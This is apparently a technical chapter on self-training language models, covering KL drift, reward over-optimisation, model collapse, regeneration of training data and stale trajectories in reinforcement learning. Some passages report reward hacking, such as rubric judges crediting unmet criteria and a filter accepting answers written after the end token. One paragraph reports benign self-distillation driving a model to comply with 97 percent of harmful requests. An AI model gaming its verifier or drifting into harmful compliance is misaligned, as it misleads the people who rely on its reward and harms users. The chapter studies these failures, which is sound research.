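### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outputs,

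KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over outputs of P × ln(P ÷ Q).

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, and training raises the probability it assigns to the first.

| Answer | Before | After | After × ln(after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.376 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.104 |
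| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.203 |

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.20 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.25, and studies of training usually put the current policy first. The KL is the same whether A or B is right, but accuracy has risen from 50 to 80 percent if A is right and halved if B is right.

The same table shows the first mismatch. Trajectories stored before the change contain answer C four times as often as the current policy's outputs do. Training on the old trajectories uses compute on outputs the model has mostly stopped producing, which is one reason developers regenerate their data.

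Fresh data removes this mismatch but doesn't stop the model from moving away from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty, KL from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps. By that rule, if one step moves the policy 0.001 nats, 100 steps move it 10 nats, even though data that is one step old would still match the policy almost perfectly.

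### Leaving the verifier's reliable range

A learned verifier is most accurate on outputs like those it was trained on, and training moves the policy away from them. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, whose ratings are expensive, and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a policy against these imperfect proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing, a pattern called *reward over-optimisation*.

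They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone and picks the highest-scoring of n outputs, while reinforcement learning changes the weights. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, they fitted the gain in gold reward, R, with

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d),

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats. Best-of-n has a KL of ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so this corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 outputs. By the same formula, the peak that Cobbe and colleagues saw at about 400 candidates was at 5 nats.

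Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. But they warn against comparing KL across methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL, although they suspected that this result depended on the training settings.

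They also considered a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true reward never falls as the proxy rises. The fall they observed therefore needs another explanation, such as systematic errors or noise with extreme values.

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons held up better, but they had no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the true gain is at most

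σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving K nats is roughly like picking the best of e^K responses. But M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so beyond some point the policy keeps moving without any information about where the better responses are.

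The gains from more comparisons therefore grow slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 percent and roughly doubles the optimal KL. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and nobody has yet shown that reinforcement learning follows the same curve.

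Dash and colleagues argue that a developer has to test the verifier on the policy's current outputs to detect this mismatch, because accuracy on a fixed test set can't reveal it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate of wrongly credited criteria with a weak judge started near 39 percent and rose about 25 percentage points during training. The mismatch doesn't always grow. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a learned reward with the answer key on all 25,600 outputs of a training run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat.

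Most developers who rely on a learned verifier have no such key. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking disagreement among several verifiers and looking for outputs with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks. Retraining the verifier as the policy changes also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank with each retraining, though the improvement began to level off after the third.

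### Leaving the starting model

A policy can also drift from its starting point when training uses no verifier. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, had the open OLMo-2 models write a billion tokens of general text, continued pretraining them on it, and repeated this for three rounds. The seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. The models wrote these passages without any opening text, but scores also fell when each passage started with a few words from the original corpus.

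They also measured *perplexity* on the original corpus. A perplexity of 11 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. After three rounds, perplexity had risen in every setting, from 11.0 to between 11.8 and 12.0 for the smaller model.

To test filtering by perplexity, Nakamura and colleagues had the smaller model write three times as much text as needed, then used that model's perplexity to select the most predictable, least predictable or middle third. After one round, perplexity on the original corpus was worse than at the start with all three filters. The benchmark average stayed at its starting score of 59.9 with the middle third, and fell to 59.8 with the most predictable text and 59.5 with the least predictable. None of these filters checks whether a passage is true, so the experiment doesn't test filtering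 for correctness.

In a control run, training on a billion tokens of real text from a curated corpus raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so the training settings alone can't explain the decline. The diversity of the generated text didn't rise and fall with performance. Lower text quality may explain the decline better, since GPT-4o chose the original corpus over the generated text in 86 percent of comparisons after one round and 98 percent after three.

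A model can change a good deal without losing knowledge, though a drop of one or two points in accuracy could mean it has lost some. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) distinguish lost knowledge from other changes. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on all of its answers without checking them, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions fell only slightly, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent.

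The model did become more confident. Its *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over its options, fell by 60 percent in four rounds. In the three-answer example, it fell from 1.03 to 0.61 nats. The original model was already far too confident, so Sumit and colleagues first corrected it with a temperature, a single number that divides the model's internal scores. With the same correction, the final model's average confidence was 4.9 points higher than its accuracy. Choosing a new temperature each round to restore the original entropy worked almost as well as fitting one to known answers.

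Among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent. This damage was harder to undo because a temperature rescales confidence but generally can't repair its ranking of right answers above wrong ones. It matters for loops that keep a model's most confident answers, since the share of wrong answers in that fifth had risen by half.

Sumit and colleagues also explain why the model sharpened. Exact samples from a model match its own probabilities on average, so the expected update from training on them is zero. For example, if a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, its samples contain them in those proportions on average. Their loop broke this rule in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer. It also used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens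 needed to cover 95 percent of the probability. As the model sharpened, this left only one token more often.

| Training data | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, top-p sampling, two passes | 80% | +4.9 points |
| The same with exact sampling | 86% | +2.6 |
| The same with one pass | 94% | −1.7 |
| Exact sampling and one pass | 100% | −7.3 |
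| A random half of the answers, two passes | 88% | −0.3 |
| The most confident half, two passes | 83% | +4.6 |
| Half of the answers replaced by reference answers | 131% | −19.0 |

With exact sampling and a single pass, entropy stayed flat, as expected from the zero-update argument, but the model became underconfident on the multiple-choice test. The two runs with exact sampling and the run that selected confident answers each used only one random seed. Selecting confident answers still looks risky, because it left the model more overconfident than training on a random half did. The argument doesn't apply to verified training, where the accepted answers are a deliberately biased sample.

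A model's behaviour can also change without a loss of accuracy. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models to imitate the predictions they made when a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", was added to the prompt. They used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely, and each updated model supplied the next predictions to imitate. At the checkpoint with the highest scores for harmful answers, Qwen3 14B complied with 97 percent of the harmful requests in a separate benchmark, up from 31 percent. Its mathematical and instruction-following abilities were intact.

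The way a model generates text can also cause drift. Masked diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, choosing each token independently of the others in the same step. Suppose two blanks should read either "San Diego" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. Filling both at once gives "San Angeles" or "Los Diego" half the time. A model that learned perfectly from these outputs would learn the mixed-up names too. Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, separates this *sampler drift* from *learning error*, the difference between the training data and what the model learns from it.

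Han trained two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for four rounds on their own answers to 2,000 GSM8K questions. The models generated these answers by filling four randomly chosen blanks per step. Over the four rounds, the first end token, which marks where an answer should stop, moved from position 199 to 47 in LLaDA's answers and from 170 to 53 in Dream's. The share of answers with text after that token rose from 27 percent for LLaDA and 45 percent for Dream to 100 percent for both.

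To separate the two causes in the first round, Han had the newly trained model write one token at a time, which removes the errors of filling several blanks at once. Any remaining difference from the training data is learning error. Learning error moved LLaDA's end token forward by 52 positions, and filling four blanks at a time moved it another 48. For Dream, the figures were 24 and 26.

Han then repeated the LLaDA run, keeping only answers scored as correct. Accuracy rose from 13.5 to 21.7 percent, but the end token still moved to position 48. When only the text before that token was counted, accuracy fell from 12.9 to 1.6 percent. The filter took the last number anywhere in the output as the answer, so it accepted numbers written after the answer should have ended. The reward therefore rose while usable answers got worse, which is also the sign of the second mismatch.

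Han chose to fill blanks at random because this is easier to analyse, though it is a poor way to generate text. In practice, these models keep the tokens they are most confident in at each step. With that rule, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 61.2 percent to 50.1 percent in one run and 39.5 percent in another. With a correctness filter, it ended at 65.2 percent, but its answers became even more alike than without the filter. Most of these conditions had only one run, and all used the same task.

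### Drift without collapse

*Model collapse* is the degradation of a model trained repeatedly on generated data. Shumailov and colleagues named it and made it widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The model first loses rare content, then most of its variety and accuracy. After nine generations, one of their models continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

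Sampling error alone can cause drift, even without a verifier. If an answer has a probability of 5 percent, 20 samples will miss it 36 percent of the time. A model that exactly fits those samples gives the answer zero probability, so later rounds of self-training cannot bring it back. A normal distribution also narrows if each round fits it to 100 samples from the previous fit. With maximum-likelihood estimation, each round removes 1 percent of the remaining variance on average, so about 37 percent is left after 100 rounds.

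The collapses under majority voting had a different cause. They came from a reward for agreement, which better sampling wouldn't have removed.

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes model collapse as progressive drift away from the target distribution, but drift often stops well short of collapse. Sumit and colleagues' model kept its accuracy through five rounds and mainly needed a new temperature. Nakamura and colleagues call their result model collapse, yet their models lost at most 2.2 points in three rounds, though the steady decline might have continued. Drift can also be the purpose of training, since a model has to change to improve.

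### Mixing in outside data

Theoretical results on outside data are fairly encouraging in the long run, but much less so over a realistic number of rounds. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) reports that earlier work found degradation can grow without limit when each round's data replaces the last, but stays bounded when data accumulates. The paper studies the accumulating case with a normal distribution. Each round adds a mix of real samples and samples from the current fit, and the distribution is then refitted to all the data collected so far, with no labels to distinguish real samples from generated ones.

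Even if every new batch is entirely generated, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its value after the first fit. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the sum, over all rounds, of

share of the new batch that is real × share of all the data that is in the new batch

grows without limit. With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks like 1 ÷ t, where t is the round, and the sum of 1 ÷ t is infinite. Any fixed share of real data is therefore enough, even 1 percent. The share can even shrink towards zero, provided it does so slowly. A share that falls like 1 ÷ log t is enough, but one that falls like 1 ÷ √t is not.

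However, convergence can be far too slow to be useful. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly if more than half is. Their equations imply that when the share of real data, r, is below one half, the squared error eventually shrinks like t^(−2r), where t is the number of rounds. With 25 percent real data, halving the squared error takes four times as many rounds. With 1 percent, it takes about 2^50 (a million billion) times as many.

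This may explain an apparent conflict with *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), which cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data don't stop collapse and argues that more human data is needed than earlier theory implied. A guarantee about the limit can hold even if the model visibly degrades in every round that anyone will run.

Language models are also harder to restore than a normal distribution. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, their model ended up 19 points underconfident. Han filled half of each training set with answers that the original LLaDA had written one token at a time, but the first end token still moved from position 199 to 61. So outside data can correct one property while another keeps drifting or overshoots.

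A small amount of outside data can also help measure drift without being added to the training set. In *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that even a correct answer can be unlike anything in the data a model should match. They had Llama3-8B answer questions from six datasets and kept the majority answers. They compared the model's training loss on each solution with its average loss on a few human-written ones, and discarded the 20% of solutions where the two losses differed most.

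Filtering majority answers by comparing them with human-written solutions gave an average accuracy of 40.4 percent after training, compared with 34.0 percent when every majority answer was kept. The human-written set was at most 5 percent the size of the training set. Filtering with an outside reward model gave the same average, so the comparison with human solutions may have removed some wrong answers as well as unusual ones.

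## Why trajectories are regenerated from the current model

*Regeneration* means replacing or refreshing the training trajectories by sampling new ones from the current policy. The argument for it is that a model needs training on the mistakes it makes now, that stored trajectories show the mistakes of an earlier model, and that reweighting those trajectories can't make up for the difference when outputs are long.

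### Old mistakes and importance weights

Suppose an early policy often fails Beth's cookie problem because it takes a batch to be one dozen. Training mostly removes that error, and the policy's main remaining error is writing 8 × 12 = 86. Most of the failed trajectories stored from the early policy still contain the first error. Training on them with GRPO would mostly discourage an error the policy now rarely makes, and would have little effect on the multiplication error. New trajectories would contain the multiplication error about as often as the policy now makes it.

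Regenerating trajectories matters less for fine-tuning on accepted trajectories, because that method never uses failures and a correct solution stays correct whichever policy generated it. However, old data still contains no solutions to problems that the early policy couldn't solve.

*Importance weighting* is the standard way to correct for the difference without new samples. Each stored output gets a weight,

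weight = probability under the current policy ÷ probability under the policy that wrote it.

In the earlier three-answer example, training moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 80, 15 and 5 percent. The weights are therefore 1.6, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying the old shares by these weights gives the new ones (for A, 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8), so a large enough stored sample can replace a new one. But the correction can't supply outputs that the old policy never produced.

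The probability of a long output is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is the product of the ratios between each token's probability under the current policy and under the old one. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens 1 percent more likely, the weight is 1.01^500, or about 145, and if it makes each 1 percent less likely, the weight is about 0.007. In a batch of eight trajectories, one might have a weight of 145 and the rest a weight of 1. The *effective sample size*, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then 1.1, so almost the whole update comes from one trajectory.

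These figures assume that every token shifts in the same direction. If the 1 percent differences had random signs, they would largely cancel, and the weight would typically lie between about 0.8 and 1.25. But training shifts probabilities systematically, and extreme weights appear in practice. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on math, reasoning and tool-use tasks, a few stale trajectories came to dominate the updates, and that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted how noisy the updates became.

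GRPO avoids the product by weighting each token separately and clipping the weights, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. This keeps any single weight small but makes the correction inexact. A token's weight accounts for how often the current policy would choose that token after the preceding text, but not for how often it would have written that text.

### Learning to recover from one's own errors

The best-known theoretical support for the first premise comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the problem that plain imitation trains the program only on situations the expert encounters. After its first error, the program may reach a situation the expert never encountered, for which it has learned nothing useful, and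 so make more errors.

If the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. For an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps, this bound is 100. If the first error ruined every later step, the program would get about 37 steps wrong on average, compared with one if errors didn't affect later steps.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The program first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts by itself while the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action. These labelled situations join all the earlier data, the program trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has a total cost of at most

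expert's cost + u × T × ε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations the program reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, ε_N = 1 percent and T = 100 steps, the middle term is 1. The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from errors. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation.

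One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. With plain imitation, more laps of expert driving didn't reduce falls, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. The DAgger policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The gain was smaller in a test closer to language modelling, in which a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at each letter to help identify the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6 percent accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5 percent. Only a small part of the input in this test depended on the program's earlier guesses.

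A language model's input depends heavily on its earlier choices, because it predicts each token from those it has already written. But DAgger also assumes a reliable expert. A person supplied the right steering for the kart, and in a test with Super Mario Bros., a planner with access to the game's internal state chose which buttons to press. A self-training loop has only a verifier, which usually judges whole trajectories and doesn't supply the right next step. DAgger's guarantee assumes correct labels, so it doesn't extend to a loop whose labels may be wrong.

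In a robotics study between these two cases, Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026, *ReGuide*) replaced the expert's labels with a check on whether the robot completed its task. They ran the current policy with a guidance signal that steered it back when it strayed, then trained it on the successful runs. Success rates on four manipulation tasks rose to between 1.3 and 7.7 times their starting values. With equal amounts of data, guided runs helped more than unguided ones, so fresh runs alone do not explain the gain. Much of it came from examples of recovery.

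### Correcting stored answers and one's own

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested the first two premises directly in language models. Their model answered a question, was told that its answer might contain an error, and answered again with no information about whether the first answer was right.

Pair-SFT collects wrong answers from the original model once, pairs each with a correct answer, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. During training on math problems, the model became better at correcting the original model's wrong answers, even on problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting its own. Fine-tuning had changed its first answers, so the stored mistakes no longer resembled the ones it was making.

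The same contrast appeared in programming. The first column of results below shows how often each model repaired faulty programs written by a different model, PaLM 2. The other columns show each model's results on its two attempts at HumanEval problems. *SCoRe*, Kumar and colleagues' method, trains the model with reinforcement learning on its current attempts.

| Training | Repairs of PaLM 2's programs | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
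|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

Pair-SFT and SCoRe performed almost equally on another model's programs, but on the model's own programs, Pair-SFT hurt performance while SCoRe improved it considerably. A developer who tested only on the other model's programs would have missed this difference.

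Fresh data explains only part of SCoRe's advantage. With ordinary reinforcement learning on fresh attempts, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. To counter this, SCoRe adds a preliminary stage that improves second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's. It also adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. On math problems, the second attempt gained 4.4 points over the first with the full method, 2.2 without the preliminary stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Kumar and colleagues conclude that fresh data fixes the mismatch between stored and current mistakes but doesn't keep the model from learning to stop correcting itself.

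### The periodic loop

A loop with periodic regeneration repeats six steps:

1. Sample several trajectories for each training prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with the verifier.
3. Select which ones to keep, with a limit per prompt so that easy problems don't crowd out hard ones.
4. Discard the trajectories from earlier rounds, or merge the new ones with them.
5. Train either the original model or the latest policy on the result, and stop when the reward on held-out prompts stops rising.
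6. Test the new policy on separate problems, preferably with a more reliable check than the training verifier. If it has improved, return to step 1.

An early large-scale example is ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues applied to Google's PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). In each round they sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, 240,000 in all, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. They also sampled 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection.

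"EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step samples and filters outputs to estimate what the policy's outputs would look like if all of them earned the reward, and the second fine-tunes the policy towards that estimate. If each step is exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of earning the reward never falls. This guarantee applies to the verifier's reward, so outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts count as successes.

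A more recent loop does nearly the opposite in steps 4 and 5. *EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used robot models that predict both a video of what will happen and the actions that should produce it. The model generated complete attempts at new tasks without moving a robot. One verifier, a vision-language model, checked whether the video showed the task being completed. A second reconstructed the actions from the video and compared them with the actions the model had proposed. Each round generated 2,800 attempts in the simulated tasks, merged the accepted ones with those from earlier rounds and with the original training data, and continued training from the latest weights for 1,000 updates.

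Four rounds of self-training raised the average success rate of the model Cosmos3 on seven simulated tasks from 26.9 to 68.0 percent. The same total number of updates without self-training raised it to only 31.6 percent. The main test used the same scenes the model had generated its attempts from, so part of the gain may be specific to those scenes.

These loops, one-off generation and reinforcement learning can be ordered by how many times the policy is updated before it generates new data.

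| Arrangement | Updates before regeneration | Old data | Training continues from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off generation, such as Pair-SFT | All of them | – | Original model |
| Periodic rounds, ReST-EM | A full fine-tuning run | Discarded | Original model |
| Periodic rounds, EVO-WAM | 500 or 1,000 | Accumulated | Latest policy |
| Reinforcement learning in batches, DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | Discarded | Latest policy |
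| Fully online reinforcement learning | 1 | Discarded | Latest policy |

Data that the current policy has just generated is *on-policy*, and strictly only the last row trains on nothing else.

### More rounds or more samples

Extra rounds require more sampling, so a developer could instead draw the same number of samples in one larger round. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches with PaLM 2-L, the largest model they used. One round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3 percent accuracy on MATH, while three ordinary rounds, with about the same total number of samples, gave 41.9 percent. The 1.6-point difference is modest evidence that regenerating solutions from the current model helps. They ran each approach only once, and in another experiment accuracy dipped slightly when they doubled the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000, which they attributed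 to chance variation.

On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered accuracy on new problems while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has less than a third as many problems as MATH. Regeneration supplies new answers to the same questions, so it does little to stop the model memorising a small set of questions.

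### Restarting or continuing

ReST-EM fine-tunes the original model in every round, as STaR did, whereas an earlier version of the method, ReST, continued from the latest policy. When Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming problems, accuracy on APPS was similar, but restarting gave substantially better results on HumanEval, which wasn't part of the training. Restarting limits how far the policy drifts from the original model, because what it learned in earlier rounds carries over only through the new trajectories.

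Returning to the original model may also limit forgetting. Singh and colleagues warn that when a method regenerates data for every small batch and never returns to the original model, the model being trained can become good at the training task while losing other abilities. Their own models showed no major losses on 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language model tests. Frequent regeneration doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, because a model can drift from its starting point even when it trains on fresh data.

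Training from scratch repeats training that the latest policy has already had. For robots, Lin and colleagues offer the choice of continuing from the latest policy or starting from scratch. Continuing takes less compute and preserves what the policy can do, while starting from scratch helps when the existing policy is a poor starting point. EVO-WAM continues from the latest policy but keeps the original training data in the mix, and it largely kept its performance on tasks it could already do.

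### Replacing or accumulating data

Old trajectories add variety, and discarding them wastes the compute that produced them. The main argument for keeping them comes from research on model collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed a chain of linear models, each fitted to noisy data generated by its predecessors. If each round's data replaces the last, the expected error after n rounds is n times the error of the first fit. If all the data accumulates, the multiplier is

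1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In round n, the new batch is only one part in n of the accumulated data. Its noise shifts the fit by 1/n as much, and squaring gives 1/n².

Accumulated datasets are also larger, and size alone could explain their benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third arrangement, in which the latest model generates an entirely new dataset each round, as large as the accumulated one would be. Over n rounds, the error grows roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, slowly but without limit.

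| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The same pattern appeared in small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch each round on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with model outputs raised the error on held-out text in every setting, while adding the outputs to the stories kept it level or lowered it. With an image model, accumulating data only slowed the decline.

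The result doesn't transfer directly to self-training with a verifier. It requires the original real data to stay in the collection, as *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) stresses. In a loop such as ReST-EM, the oldest batch consists of the first policy's accepted outputs, including false positives, which accumulation would keep in the training set permanently. The linear analysis also has no verifier and no policy that is meant to improve. Bounded error is a good outcome for a model that should stay close to its source, but a self-trained model should move beyond its first policy.

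Accumulating data across rounds also shrinks the share that comes from the current policy. With equal batches, that share is a quarter in round four and a tenth in round ten. DAgger accumulates data too, but *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that its guarantee doesn't require this. Any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight can instead learn from each new dataset in turn. Accumulation suits fine-tuning on accepted trajectories, because they stay correct if the verifier was right. It suits reinforcement learning less well, because that also trains on old failures.

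### Refreshing the verifier

A learned judge may need updating as the policy moves away from the outputs on which the judge was reliable, unlike an answer key, whose correct answers don't depend on what the policy writes. The earlier results on retrained reward models suggest updating the judge along with the data, which requires new human or otherwise trustworthy labels in each round.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues kept the threshold of their action check fixed across rounds. A real robot still improved at three tasks, even though the verifiers had scored only imagined attempts at them. A fixed threshold also makes rounds comparable, because a rise in the acceptance rate can't come from a looser standard. The rise can still come from a policy that has learned to make errors the verifier misses, and generating new trajectories doesn't solve that problem.

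### What fresh trajectories cost

Generation is slow, and the time it takes varies widely between trajectories. Suppose eight machines each generate one trajectory. Seven finish in 2 minutes, and the last takes 20. If training can't start until all eight are ready, the machines are idle for 126 of 160 machine-minutes, or 79 percent of the time.

The delays are worst for models that use tools. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that a single run on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, can take more than 100 minutes and over 80 rounds of interaction, even with a small batch. A training loop that waited for such runs before every update would make very few updates.

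*Asynchronous* reinforcement learning avoids the wait by generating and training at the same time on separate machines. The generating machines receive the latest weights only at intervals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whose account of this design draws on work by Noukhovitch and colleagues, adds that longer intervals would make it easier to spread training across several data centres. The drawback of asynchronous training is that every trajectory is somewhat out of date by the time the policy learns from it.

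*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that reduces idle time by training on finished trajectories while others are still in progress, yet stays strictly on-policy. It reports substantially faster processing with similar training results. Such a pipeline still has to generate every trajectory anew.

### How stale the data can be

With standard algorithms, older data generally gives worse results. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on trajectories that were 0, 32, 64, 128 or 256 updates old. They used each trajectory only once, so repetition did not affect the comparison. Accuracy rose more slowly and ended lower the older the data was.

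Much smaller delays can also matter. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base fell with all three algorithms tested when the number of updates per batch of trajectories rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) found that with staler data, GRPO training became less stable and the policy lost variety faster.

But the fault may lie more in the algorithm than in the data. Zheng and colleagues repeated their run with data 256 updates old and no clipping. Accuracy rose well above that of the clipped run, and at times matched training on fresh data, before the run collapsed. They call this "prosperity before collapse". The stale trajectories evidently contained enough information to learn from, and clipping had discarded part of it. Clipping mostly affected tokens where the policy's next-token predictions were uncertain, which are often the most informative.

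Their alternative, M2PO, limits the average of

(ln(token's probability now ÷ its probability when written))²

over a batch. If the average exceeds 0.04, M2PO drops the most extreme tokens until it no longer does. It considers only tokens whose update would push the two policies further apart. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. If one token has become twice as likely and another half as likely, their logarithms average zero, while the squares average 0.48.

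M2PO dropped 0.06 percent of tokens over training, compared with 1.22 percent for ordinary clipping. With trajectories at least 256 updates old, it matched the accuracy of GRPO on fresh data across models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This weakens the third premise, because although exact reweighting fails for long outputs, an approximate correction that removes a few extreme tokens can work well.

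*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the damage more narrowly to tokens in below-average trajectories that the current policy has already become much less likely to write. Pushing their probability down further destabilises training, mostly through the text that follows them. The old error in the cookie example would be of this kind, so training on it could destabilise the model as well as waste compute. When the method ignored the text following such tokens and allowed weights of up to 5, it matched or exceeded ordinary GRPO on five models in about half the time.

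Other methods have also worked with stale data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues reduced the learning rate whenever the effective sample size fell, and kept training stable with data up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports results equal to or better than GRPO's on competition math and programming, with fewer samples. Moderately stale data can therefore be harmless, at least on tasks with answer keys or tests, where most of these experiments took place.

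Counting the updates since data was generated also doesn't fully measure how stale it is, because the policy moves further per update when the learning rate is higher. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the age of the data and the learning rate while training two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, on math problems. They added no correction for staleness beyond GRPO's own. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

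| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

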